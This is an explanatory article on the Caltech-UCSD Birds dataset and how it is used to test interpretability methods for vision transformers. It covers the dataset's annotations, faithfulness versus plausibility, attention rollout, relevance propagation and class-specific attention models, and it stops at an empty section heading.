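# Vision transformers and the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset as a test of interpretability methods

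## Bird photographs, vision transformers and kinds of explanation

The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labeled with the species, the positions of the bird's parts and a long list of visible traits. Computer vision researchers built CUB to study recognition, but it has since become a standard test for interpretability methods, which aim to show why a trained model gives its answer. Many of the models tested are now vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut a picture into square patches and pass information between them. Older work mostly uses convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and combine local patterns into larger ones. A method that works on one kind of network may not work on the other.

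### Where the dataset came from

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) presented CUB in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* as an extension of a smaller collection from the year before. The group, from the University of California, San Diego and the California Institute of Technology, roughly doubled the number of photographs per species and added the part positions. They took their species list from an online field guide, searched Flickr for pictures, and had workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk remove the bad ones.

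The dataset's creators chose birds because all birds share the same basic parts, while the species range from very different (a pelican and a sparrow) to nearly identical. Even experts find many sparrows hard to tell apart. Recognition methods of the time often summarised a picture by counting colours and textures, discarding most of the information about where they appeared. This worked well enough for distinguishing broad categories of object, but much less well for two sparrows that differ in a stripe on the head. Shared parts suggested a solution, since one beak detector could in principle serve all 200 species.

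The traits came from an online identification tool, the kind where a birdwatcher picks a belly colour and a bill shape and gets a list of possible species. Wah and colleagues pointed out that most earlier datasets with such traits did not record where the traits appeared, although a trait like "blue belly" refers to a body part as well as a colour.

None of this had to do with explaining neural networks, but it suited that purpose well. A birdwatcher justifies an identification by pointing at a part and naming a trait, and CUB records both for every photograph. Researchers can therefore check whether a heat map highlights the wing, or whether the annotators agreed with a model's output of "black wing". The similarity of the species also helps. Every class in CUB is a bird, so highlighting the bird explains almost nothing, whereas highlighting a dog is good enough to explain why a picture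 shows a dog and not a car. A useful explanation on CUB has to identify the detail that separates one species from similar ones.

That detail still causes trouble for general-purpose models. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested several multimodal models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with questions about CUB photographs at successively finer levels of classification. Every model became less accurate as the questions moved closer to species level.

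### One photograph through the network

ViT-B/16 is the "base" size of vision transformer, with patches 16 pixels on a side. When a ViT-B/16 trained on CUB is given a photograph of a sparrow, software first resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch token, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. It then puts one extra vector at the front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information from all of them, bringing the total to 197 vectors.

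These pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which the tokens exchange information, followed by a small network that processes every token separately. For the attention step, write the tokens as the rows of a matrix Z. Three learned matrices turn Z into queries Q, keys K and values V, and the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV,

where d is the length of each query and key vector (64 in this model). The entry of QKᵀ for a given pair of tokens is large when the query of the first matches the key of the second. Dividing by √d keeps these products from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then turns every row into positive weights that add up to 1.

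For example, if the class token's query has a scaled score of 3 with a patch on the sparrow's head and 1 with a patch of branch, the head patch's value vector gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight in the mixture as the branch patch's. The layer then adds the mixture to the class token's existing vector. It updates all 197 tokens this way at once, so a patch token on the wing also takes in information from the head, the tail and the background.

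Each layer runs 12 such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. One photograph therefore produces 144 attention tables of 197 by 197 weights. After the last layer, the classifier discards the patch tokens and multiplies the class token by a final matrix to get 200 scores, one per species. The species with the highest score is the answer. Patches can influence that answer only through the class token's row in the attention tables, which is why many people have tried to read that row as an explanation.

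### How much of a bird fits in a patch

Most CUB photographs measure roughly 500 by 500 pixels. Shrinking one to 224 by 224 makes each 16-pixel patch cover about 36 by 36 pixels of the original, or half a percent of the picture. *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (Kriuk and Sobhy, 2026) reports that the box annotators drew around the bird fills 52% of the picture on average in the centre-cropped views used for testing. A box that fills half the picture holds about 98 patches and, if square, is about ten patches wide. A sparrow 14 centimetres long that spans such a box from bill to tail gets one patch for every 1.4 centimetres, so a single patch can fit the whole bill and perhaps some of the face.

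This limits any explanation drawn on the patch grid. Such an explanation can single out the front of the head, but it can't separate the bill's colour from its shape. The coarse grid also lowers accuracy somewhat. Kriuk and Sobhy trained a small transformer with 14-pixel patches on CUB and got 88.5% of test photographs right at 224 pixels and 90.2% at 448. The larger input has four times as many patches and took about five times the computation.

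Resolution may be only part of the problem, though. In *Subtoken Vision Transformer for Fine-grained Recognition*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that another part is representing each patch with a single vector, whatever it contains. Their network enlarges the most important tenth of the patches, cuts each into four, and adds the pieces as extra tokens. They tested it on a harder task than usual, in which the model gets labels for only half of the species and has to sort the remaining photographs into groups. On CUB, the share sorted correctly rose from 87.4% to 91.8%, and for the unlabelled species from 88.5% to 94.6%. Since the enlarged pieces contain no new detail from the photograph, a single token per patch seems to lose some of the information in the pixels.

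### From 10% to above 92%

Wah and colleagues published two baselines with the photographs. In the first, a program received the uncropped picture, estimated where the bird's parts were and then classified it. It named the right species 10.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. In the second, the program received the true part positions, and accuracy rose only to 17.3%. The main obstacle was evidently that the colour and texture counts used in 2011 held too little information about the species, even when they came from the right place.

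Convolutional networks scored much higher. *Exploring Vision Transformers for Fine-grained Classification* (Conde and Turgutlu, 2021) lists accuracies from 77.8% for VGG-16, an early deep network, to 90.0% for the best convolutional method in its comparison table. These scores use the now-standard split of CUB, with 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing, or about 30 training photographs per species. The 2011 baselines had 52 per species, so the comparison, if anything, favors them.

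He, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe *TransFG* as the first study of vision transformers on fine-grained classes. On CUB, they found that a plain ViT-B/16 at 448 pixels already reached 90.3% accuracy, 0.1 percentage points below the best earlier result they cite. They then added a selection step before the last layer. It multiplies together the attention tables of the earlier layers to trace how information has moved from the input, then picks the patch with the highest weight for each head. Only those 12 patch tokens and the class token enter the last layer. This raised accuracy to 91.0%. Adding a training term that pushes the class tokens of different species apart raised it to 91.5%. Using overlapping patches as well raised it to 91.7%, but the model took well over twice as long to train.

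He and colleagues also wrote that their pictures "clearly prove the interpretability" of the method. The pictures show the selected patches and the overall attention for three randomly drawn images from each dataset. On the birds, the patches fall on heads, wings and tails. Conde and Turgutlu, who raised a plain ViT-B/16 from 89.4% to 91.0% by zooming in where attention was high, made a similar claim from similar evidence. CUB includes marked part positions, so both groups could have counted how often attention landed on a part. But even a high count would not have shown which parts of the image the model used. The 12 tokens that reach TransFG's last layer have already exchanged information with other tokens in the earlier layers, so a token at the head's position also carries information from elsewhere in the image.

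Accuracy has changed little since. HERBS, a 2023 method, has a published score of 93.1%, and a GWU research blog (2024) reports 93.01% from a rerun. *H3Former* (2025) reached 92.7%. *DINOv3* (2025) reached 92.4% with a very large transformer pretrained without labels, training only a linear classifier on the birds. The best 2026 result on the standard task appears to be 92.6%, in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026). The online index Wizwand also has 93.1% at the top of one of its fine-grained lists for CUB. It shows accuracies up to 97.4% under other task names, but these may come from different set-ups.

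A tenth of a percentage point on this test is about six photographs. *Elusive Images* (2024) describes new methods as beating old ones by "mere tenths of a percent", and gives the example of a Pomarine Jaeger, a seabird, that all the leading models misclassified. Some of the gain in accuracy since 2011 may also come from overlap between datasets. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, on which many of these networks were pretrained, so their pretraining data may have included some of the test photographs.

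### Three families of explanation

An attention map is the easiest explanation to produce, because the network computes the weights anyway. The usual method takes the class token's row from the last layer, averages it over the heads, drops the class token's weight on itself and colours the 14 by 14 grid with the remaining 196 numbers. Such maps find the bird. Kriuk and Sobhy used one to choose a quarter of the picture for a second pass at higher resolution, and 87% of the chosen cells fell inside the bird's box, against 52% for random cells. Accuracy was 90.1% with the attention map and 89.0% with a model trained on random cells. Attention is therefore a good guide to where useful detail lies, but it is less clear whether it explains the answer. A weight gives the share of a value vector that goes into the mixture, not what the vector contains or what the classifier does with it. Earlier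 work cited by He and colleagues found that raw weights need not match importance.

Part prototypes build the explanation into the classifier. During training, the model learns a set of feature vectors, each of which can be shown to the user as a patch from a training photograph. For a new photograph, the model compares the features at each location with the stored vectors and adds up the similarities to score each species. The user reads the result as "this head looks like that head". The method was first used with convolutional networks and later with transformers. It is appealing because the similarities produce the score, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. Its weakness is that the vector stored at the head's position may also describe other things, so the match may not be based on the head alone.

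A concept bottleneck model gives its explanation in named concepts. It first predicts a list of traits, such as a black wing or a cone-shaped bill, and then predicts the species from those predictions. A person can read the list, correct a wrong entry and see whether the predicted species changes. CUB was an obvious dataset for training such models because its images are annotated with traits, though much of the evidence about these models comes from convolutional networks. The basic design does not show where each trait appears in the image. A trait's score also may not measure what its name suggests, because the model is trained to make the "black wing" score agree with annotators, and it can do so using something other than the colour of the wing.

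### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations from all three families are expected to be faithful and plausible. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used, and *plausibility* is how closely it matches what a person would expect or point to.

Tomczyk and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is plausible but badly unfaithful. They took an existing transformer that explains its answers by attributing evidence to parts of the bird, painted over one of those parts with the mean colour, and ran the model again. It still attributed 99% of the original evidence to the blank area, because that evidence had come from elsewhere in the picture through attention. The original explanation would have seemed reasonable to anyone, since it pointed at a real part of the bird.

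A map can also be faithful but unconvincing. If a classifier recognised the jaeger by the open sea behind it, a faithful map would highlight the water, which a birdwatcher would reject as a way to identify a bird. That map would still be more useful than a convincing but unfaithful one, because it would show the user that the model may fail on a jaeger photographed on land.

To test plausibility, a researcher compares the explanation with a human standard, such as CUB's labels for part positions and traits. To test faithfulness, the researcher changes the picture or the model's internal features and checks whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies. A heat map can therefore match the marked position of the wing perfectly while the model relies on the tail.

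Researchers also differ in how strictly they define faithfulness. Tomczyk and colleagues require that the evidence credited to a region be computed from that region alone, which rules out every ordinary transformer whose patches have exchanged information. Under a looser standard, removing the region only has to change the answer by about as much as the explanation predicts. Even this is hard to test, because the training photographs don't include birds with flat-coloured holes in them, and the network may be reacting to the hole as well as to the missing part.

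## What the annotations record and what they can test

Plausibility is easier to test than faithfulness because CUB already includes human annotations to compare explanations against. The annotations are of several types, most of them made by Mechanical Turk workers with no training in ornithology. Each type allows a different test of an explanation.

| Layer | How people produced it | Test it permits | What the test leaves open |
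|---|---|---|---|
| Species label | Flickr search by name, then crowd workers removed wrong pictures | Whether accuracy depends on the highlighted pixels | Which property of those pixels matters |
| Bounding box | A crowd worker drew one box per photograph | Whether a heat map lands on the bird | Which part of the bird it shows |
| 15 part keypoints | Five workers clicked each part, and the median became the label | Whether a map or score peaks near a named part | How far the part extends, and whether the model used it |
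| 312 attributes | One worker per photograph answered 28 questions and rated their certainty | Whether a "black wing" score agrees with a person | Where in the picture the score came from |
| Segmentation mask (later) | An outline separates the bird's pixels from the background | Whether a heat map stays on the bird itself | Which part of the bird it shows |
| Ten captions (later) | Crowd workers described the bird in a sentence each | Whether a written explanation names traits that people mention | Traits that nobody thought to mention |
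| Gaze maps (later) | Five novices per photograph sat in front of an eye tracker | Whether a heat map resembles where people look | Whether the model needs the same details as a person |

### Species labels and boxes

The species labels are more accurate than the workers' skill would suggest. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a sparrow quiz with 37 possible answers and picture galleries to consult. Even the combined vote of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. Flickr searches compensated for much of this error, because a search for a species name returned the right bird about 84% of the time before any filtering.

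Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology then checked all of CUB for the same paper and found 494 wrong labels. That is 4.2% of the photographs, although the paper gives 4.4%. In 242 cases the bird belonged to another of the 200 species, and in 252 it belonged to none of them.

Van Horn and colleagues found that corrupting 5 to 15% of the training labels raised the test error by only about one percentage point. Wrong labels in the test set matter more, because even a model that named every bird correctly would be marked wrong on them. If the errors are spread evenly, such a model would score about 96% on the original labels.

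Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020), in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (fine-grained visual categorisation), used the experts' corrections to make a cleaned version called CUB++. They moved the misplaced photographs and dropped the 252 that fitted no species, 119 from the training set and 133 from the test set. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for all ten convolutional methods they trained, far more than the tenths of a point that often separate new methods from old ones.

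Label errors also affect how explanations are scored. Suppose a model correctly identifies a mislabeled bird, and the explanation highlights the mark that proves the identification. A test that examines only answers that match the label discards this case, and a test that compares the traits the model used with those of the labeled species counts it as a failure.

The filtering also made the collection easier than real-world photos. Workers threw out an average of 11.6% of the correct pictures of each species, and Van Horn and colleagues report that these tended to be the difficult ones. Tests of explanations therefore use photos in which the birds' parts are unusually easy to see.

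Bounding boxes allow only a weak test, since a uniform heat map would put about half of its weight inside the box. A segmentation mask is stricter because it excludes the branches and sky in the corners of the box, but it too only separates bird from background.

### Part clicks

Five workers marked the keypoint at the centre of each part or reported that the part was hidden. Of the 15 parts, eight are on the body (back, belly, breast, tail, two wings and two legs) and seven are close together around the head (beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes).

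Crowd workers are good at marking the parts of a bird. Van Horn and colleagues gave a task similar to the dataset's, with 11 parts, to Mechanical Turk workers and to birdwatchers recruited through the Cornell Lab's Facebook page. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the Mechanical Turk workers were faster. Both got roughly one or two parts wrong per photograph, depending on how many people's clicks were combined.

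Wah and colleagues released every worker's clicks along with the medians, so anyone can measure how much people disagree. To measure error for each part, they divided the distance between the predicted and annotated positions by the standard deviation of the workers' clicks, so that an average worker scores 1. Their 2011 part detector scored 2.47, with the error capped at 5 for any one part. An advantage of this scale is that the same distance counts as a smaller error for parts that people find hard to place.

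A fixed radius is simpler but cruder. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, count a hit when a score's peak is within 15% of the box's diagonal from the keypoint. In a square box ten patches wide, that radius is about two patches, and the circle covers 14% of the box. A peak on the beak could easily also count as a hit for the forehead or throat. The test can therefore distinguish the head from the tail, but not one part of the face from another.

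A keypoint also has no size. Maji's *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques* distinguishes landmark annotations, which give a position, from part boxes, which also give an extent. The difference hardly matters for an eye, but a wing can stretch along half the bird, so a heat map could highlight a real wing bar and still miss the wing's keypoint.

### Attributes

The attributes are the noisiest annotations. A worker answered 28 questions about each photograph, such as what colour the belly was, which had 15 choices. The choices for all 28 questions make up the 312 yes-or-no attributes. The worker also rated their certainty on a four-step scale, from "not visible" to "definitely".

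Only one worker judged each photograph, so there is no median to reduce the effect of mistakes and no way to measure how often two workers would have agreed. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) note that some workers call a belly red where others call it rufous, a reddish brown. Maji notes more generally that the everyday words that make crowdsourcing possible may be too imprecise to distinguish closely related species.

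Some answers describe things that the photograph doesn't show. Saralajew and colleagues give an example in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked attributes of the body and tail. Perhaps the worker guessed from the head. The certainty ratings should help to filter out such answers. But among the 112 attributes that most concept models use, only about 55% of the judgments carry the highest rating, so keeping only those would discard the other 45%.

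Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the workers' answers alone, without the pictures. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, which is far better than guessing but far below what image classifiers achieve, so the answers contain some real information. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote within each species, but this introduces new errors when a bird doesn't look typical of its species.

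Birds of the same species mostly have the same wing colour, so a model could match even a perfectly accurate wing-colour label by recognising the species from the bird's head and outputting that species' usual wing colour.

### Captions and gaze

The captions are less restrictive than the attribute list, since their writers could mention any trait in their own words. This makes them useful for judging explanations written as sentences. But a trait's absence from all ten captions is hard to interpret, because the writers may not have thought it worth mentioning.

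The gaze data come from Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*. They recruited 25 people with no special knowledge of birds. Each participant first studied pictures of two similar species for as long as they liked. They then saw a new photograph of one of the two for three seconds and had to say which species it showed, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Five participants viewed each photograph in CUB. The researchers turned each fixation into a blurred spot, weighted by its duration, and added the spots together to make a map.

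*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared these maps with heat maps from three kinds of network. On test photographs, the average correlation with human gaze was 0.74 for a convolutional network (ResNet-50), 0.60 for a ViT and 0.13 for Vision Mamba, which processes the patches as a sequence. But the ViT was the most accurate, at 87.6% against 84.5% and 84.3% for the other two. Stefani and colleagues state that resembling a human doesn't make a model better.

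I would be wary of attributing even the ranking to the networks, because each kind of network had its own explanation method. The convolutional network's maps came from a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which turns into soft blobs when enlarged, and the gaze maps look similar. The ViT's maps had four times as many cells and showed finer detail, so some of the difference in correlation may come from the blur.

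The participants also had an easier task than the models. They only had to tell apart two species they had just seen, whereas a classifier has to rule out 199 alternatives. If the two species differed in throat colour, it made sense to look at the throat. Stefani and colleagues suggest that an ornithologist would know in advance which details to check, while a novice's gaze depends on which two species are shown.

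### What other datasets lack

Other datasets have each of these layers, but few have so many on the same photographs. NABirds, which Van Horn and colleagues built with the help of birdwatchers, is larger than CUB and has cleaner labels. It contains 48,562 photographs in 555 categories, with bounding boxes and 11 annotated parts. It also has separate categories for sexes, ages and plumages that look different, whereas CUB groups them by species. NABirds has no counterpart to CUB's attribute list, however, so researchers can use it to check whether an explanation points at the wing, but not whether the model is right to call the wing black.

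CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has the opposite gap, with 40 attributes but only a handful of facial landmarks. Its attributes are also unreliable. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that independent annotators were at least 95% consistent on only 12 of the 40, and no better than chance on three. It also recommends adding an "information not visible" option, which CUB's certainty scale has had from the start.

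PartImageNet outlines the parts of many kinds of animals and objects pixel by pixel. Unlike a keypoint, an outline shows the size of a part, but PartImageNet doesn't list each part's traits.

Wah and colleagues linked CUB's attribute groups to body parts, so a researcher can check whether a score called "wing colour" is highest on the wing.

### Why a match only measures plausibility

Suppose M(x) is the heat map offered as an explanation for photograph x, and k(x) is the human annotation. A keypoint, mask or gaze test computes the average over many photographs of some similarity

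s(M(x), k(x)).

The classifier doesn't appear in this formula. It can affect the result only through M, and the test doesn't check whether M depends on it.

A part detector trained on CUB's keypoints could learn to mark the beak perfectly. If its output were presented as the explanation for a classifier, it would get a perfect keypoint score for the beak whether the classifier was an excellent ViT or a network with random weights. The same problem can arise to a lesser degree when researchers tune an explanation method to do well on keypoints. Its score can rise because the method has become better at finding bird parts, even if it describes the classifier no better than before.

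Researchers who study language models have made the same point. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which produces convincing reasons that are not guaranteed to be the model's. The paper suggests that such an explanation may be the worst kind for a judge to rely on when considering a prediction about reoffending. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for networks that process graphs, objects to calling similarity to human reasons "accuracy".

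Rong and colleagues tested whether human gaze or a network's own heat maps picked out more useful pixels. They started from blank pictures, filled in only the pixels that a map ranked highest, and trained a new network on the result. With 5% of the pixels filled in, accuracy was 81% using gaze maps and around 70% using heat maps from a trained ResNet-50.

This is good evidence that people look at informative places. It can't show that gaze explains the ResNet-50 better than the network's own maps do, because the participants had never seen the network. In one of Rong and colleagues' examples, people concentrated on white feathers on a black wing, while the network's maps highlighted the yellow head. If the network did use the head, its maps are more faithful than the gaze map, even though they look worse to a person. Training a new network tests how much information the pixels contain, but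 gives little evidence of which pixels the old network used.

There is no agreed measure of faithfulness to use instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly and must rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions.

### When a miss is informative

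Keypoints are still useful. Unlike the imaginary part detector, which can put its mark anywhere, some models have scores that researchers can trace to a definite place in the photograph. For these models, a peak in the wrong place is evidence of a real fault.

Saralajew and colleagues built a model of this kind from a convolutional network in which each feature depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. The model computes a score for every attribute at every location and keeps the highest, so a high "wing colour" score must come from something inside one known patch. The researchers did not use the keypoints in training. They tested only cases where the attribute was present, the worker was sufficiently certain, the part was visible and the model had predicted the attribute.

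When the model was trained on one shared attribute list per species, 80% of the peaks for head attributes landed near the right part, but only 18% of those for body attributes did. The model was mostly using the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail, which makes sense because the head is a good guide to the species and the species determines the whole list. Training on the workers' answers for each photograph changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body. Tails and legs still reached only 8% and 4%, probably no better than random points in the box.

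The researchers then blurred the annotated part and measured how far the score fell, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the model trained on shared lists, the average drop was 0.755 for parts of the head and 0.135 for other parts. Unlike the first test, this one involves the model's behaviour, and the two results agree. A person who looked at the wing and corrected the "wing colour" score would be correcting a score that the model had largely inferred from the head.

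Other concept models seem to have similar trouble. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) used CUB's part positions to build a benchmark for attributes tied to a body part. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts in standard models failed it, across eight backbones.

A hit is much weaker evidence than a miss. A "wing colour" score that peaks on the wing might depend on the wing's pattern rather than its colour, and the keypoint can't rule this out. In a ViT, even a miss is ambiguous, because attention mixes information between patches. A "wing colour" score that peaks on the head could still depend on the colour of the wing.

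## Attention maps as explanations

Methods for turning a ViT's attention weights into a heat map can produce quite different maps for the same photograph and prediction. The simplest method uses the class token's weights in the last layer. Others trace attention back through all the layers, or use gradients to pick out the weights that favoured one species. Some newer designs instead change the classifier so that each species has its own attention map.

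### From attention weights to a heat map

Write A_l for the attention table of layer l, averaged over its heads, with the class token as token 0. The raw map gives patch j the weight

m_j = A_L[0, j],

where L is the last layer. Because the patch tokens have exchanged information by then, a high weight on the branch might mean that the class token is collecting information about the head.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They worked on language models, but the method carries over directly. A layer adds the attention output to the tokens it already has, so if V_l holds the tokens entering layer l and we ignore everything else the layer does,

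V_{l+1} = V_l + A_l V_l = (I + A_l) V_l,

where I is the identity matrix. Halving the bracket makes each row add up to 1 again. Rollout then multiplies these matrices through the layers:

Â_l = ½(A_l + I), R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1.

The map is the class token's row of R, without its first entry.

Here is the calculation, with made-up numbers, for a network with two layers and three tokens: the class token, a patch on a sparrow's head and a patch of branch.

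| Token being updated | Attention to class, head, branch | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, head patch | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, branch patch | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

The other two rows of layer 2 don't matter, because the classifier reads only the class token. To get the class token's row of R, take the last row of the table as weights for the three rows above it:

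- head: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36
- branch: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28

The remaining 0.36 stays with the class token. The raw map puts 75% of the patch weight on the branch. Rollout puts 56% on the head because the branch token got much of its content from the head in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention and rollout on a small six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the weights with input gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because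 rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

The main limitation of attention maps as explanations is that attention weights measure only how much information moves. Attention rollout ignores the value vectors and the small network that follows each attention step. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change.

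### Making the map specific to a species

Rollout also gives the same map whichever of the 200 species one asks about. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) criticize it for this and for failing to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen species' score and passes it backwards. Each layer divides the relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, so two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 to a value get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The total relevance is supposed to stay the same from layer to layer. Multiplying two computed matrices, as attention does, doesn't preserve the total, and the skip connections (where a layer adds its output to its input) can produce huge relevances of opposite sign. Chefer and colleagues therefore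 rescale the relevances at both kinds of step.

This gives every entry of every head's attention table a relevance. The method multiplies it by the gradient, which is how fast the species' score would rise if that attention weight increased:

Ā_l = I + mean over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺, C = Ā_L ⋯ Ā_1.

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, R_l is now the relevance of the attention table in layer l, and ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. The map is again the class token's row. In the sparrow example, if more attention to the branch in layer 2 would lower the score for the chosen species and the weight's relevance is positive, the product is negative. It is therefore set to zero, which removes that route from the map, whereas rollout still gives it a weight of 0.3.

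Deleting negative products can remove useful evidence, such as a bird's lack of a wing bar, which can count strongly against a similar species. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) keep the negative values and draw them in a second colour.

### Masking patches and matching parts

Researchers usually test whether a map is faithful by masking patches in the order the map ranks them. Let p(t) be the model's probability for the species after masking a share t of the picture. The area under the curve of p against t is the average probability over the whole process. For a faithful map, this area should be small when masking starts with the most important patches, because the probability falls early, and large when it starts with the least important. Insertion is a related test that starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most important regions first, so a faithful map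 should give a large area.

Su and Luo subtract the first area from the second, so higher is better. Using a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs, they got 0.27 for rollout and 0.34 for Chefer and colleagues' method. The gap was much larger on photographs containing objects of two classes, where rollout scored 0.15 on one dataset and 0.18 on another, while Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.40 on both. This makes sense, since rollout ignores the class and so gives the same map whichever object is being explained. Rollout is at less of a disadvantage on CUB, where most photographs contain one bird, but it still can't show why the model classified that bird as a Song Sparrow rather than a Lincoln's Sparrow.

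A model whose true patch contributions are known allows a more direct check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) builds such a model by preventing patches from exchanging information through attention. Only the class token gathers information from the patches, and nothing else transforms it before the classifier, so each species' score is an exact sum of patch contributions, although pooling merges some neighbouring patches. On CUB, with blurred pixels as the filler, the model's own maps scored 0.52 for insertion and 0.14 for deletion. On the same model, an adapted version of rollout scored 0.47 and 0.19, and Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored 0.49 and 0.21. Because the patches barely mix in this model, rollout's errors probably come mostly from ignoring what the value vectors contain. The restriction reduced accuracy on CUB test photographs to 79.0%, compared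 with 84.9% for an ordinary transformer of similar size.

The other usual test compares the map with CUB's masks and keypoints. Like any comparison with human annotations, it measures plausibility, and some versions barely measure even that. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure was the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside the object's box. The boxes were so large that a random point scored 0.61. Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16 scored 0.93, but only 56% of the map's total weight fell inside the object's outline, compared with 18% for a random map. The high score mostly meant that the peak was somewhere near the middle. CUB's boxes are large too, so the same caution applies to Jeanneret and colleagues' finding that 93.4% of their maps had their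 centre of mass inside the bird's box.

Even the stricter outline test can give a high score to a map that has little to do with the model's answer. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) used DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, and measured the share of a map that falls on the bird in CUB, with a small margin around the outline. A plain linear classifier on DINOv2's class token reached 42.6%. Their own model reached 95.0%. It classifies from an average of the patch features, so its maps are tied directly to its class score. They also built a version that classifies from the class token but draws its map from patch features that play no direct part in the decision, and it reached 99.2%, the highest of all. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a high share means less without the direct connection.

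### A query or a prompt for every species

Class-specific attention can also be part of the classifier. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues published INTR (interpretable transformer) in 2024. It learns a separate query vector for each of the 200 species. A convolutional network and a transformer encoder first turn the photograph into a grid of features. Each query then attends to that grid and produces an output vector, and the model scores all 200 outputs with the same weight vector w.

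The shared vector is what makes the attention informative. Simplify the model to one attention step with one head, and leave out the query's own contribution. If α_cj is the weight that species c's query gives to patch j, and v_j is that patch's value vector, the score is

s_c = w · Σ_j α_cj v_j = Σ_j α_cj (w · v_j).

The number w · v_j is the same for every species, so two species can get different scores only if their queries distribute attention differently across the image. An ordinary classifier can apply a different set of weights to the same class token for each of the 200 species, and the attention map doesn't show those differences.

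A map of α_cj leaves out w · v_j, so a patch with a high weight may add nothing to the score or even lower it. The full model also has several heads and layers, and its features already combine information from different parts of the photograph.

Prompt-CAM, which Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to a frozen pretrained ViT. It adds one learned token per species, called a prompt, to the patch tokens and scores each prompt's output with a shared vector, as INTR does. Training changes only the prompts and this vector. The explanation is the attention of the true species' prompt in the last layer. Prompt-CAM is somewhat less accurate on CUB than a linear classifier on the same frozen features.

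Both groups claim that different heads find different traits of a species, and that each head finds the same trait across photographs. INTR's main illustration shows eight heads on four photographs of Painted Buntings, a brightly coloured songbird. On three of the photographs, each head highlights the same part of the bird. On the fourth, which the model misclassified, the maps are inconsistent. A few chosen photographs can't show how often a head stays on the same trait, but this could be counted using CUB's keypoints.

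Both groups also used insertion and deletion. INTR was compared with heat maps computed on a separate convolutional classifier, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion curves aren't comparable between models whose probabilities are calibrated differently, so they rescale them.

Prompt-CAM tests the heads more directly. It replaces one head's attention with equal weights on all patches, each time choosing the head whose replacement hurts the prediction least, and repeats this until the model gets the species wrong. The heads still unchanged at that point are the ones the answer depended on. Because this procedure changes the model's computation, it gives better evidence of faithfulness than the attention maps do. It shows that the answer depended on these heads' attention patterns, but not that the heads were responding to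 the trait a viewer sees in the highlighted area.

### Training on captions or labels

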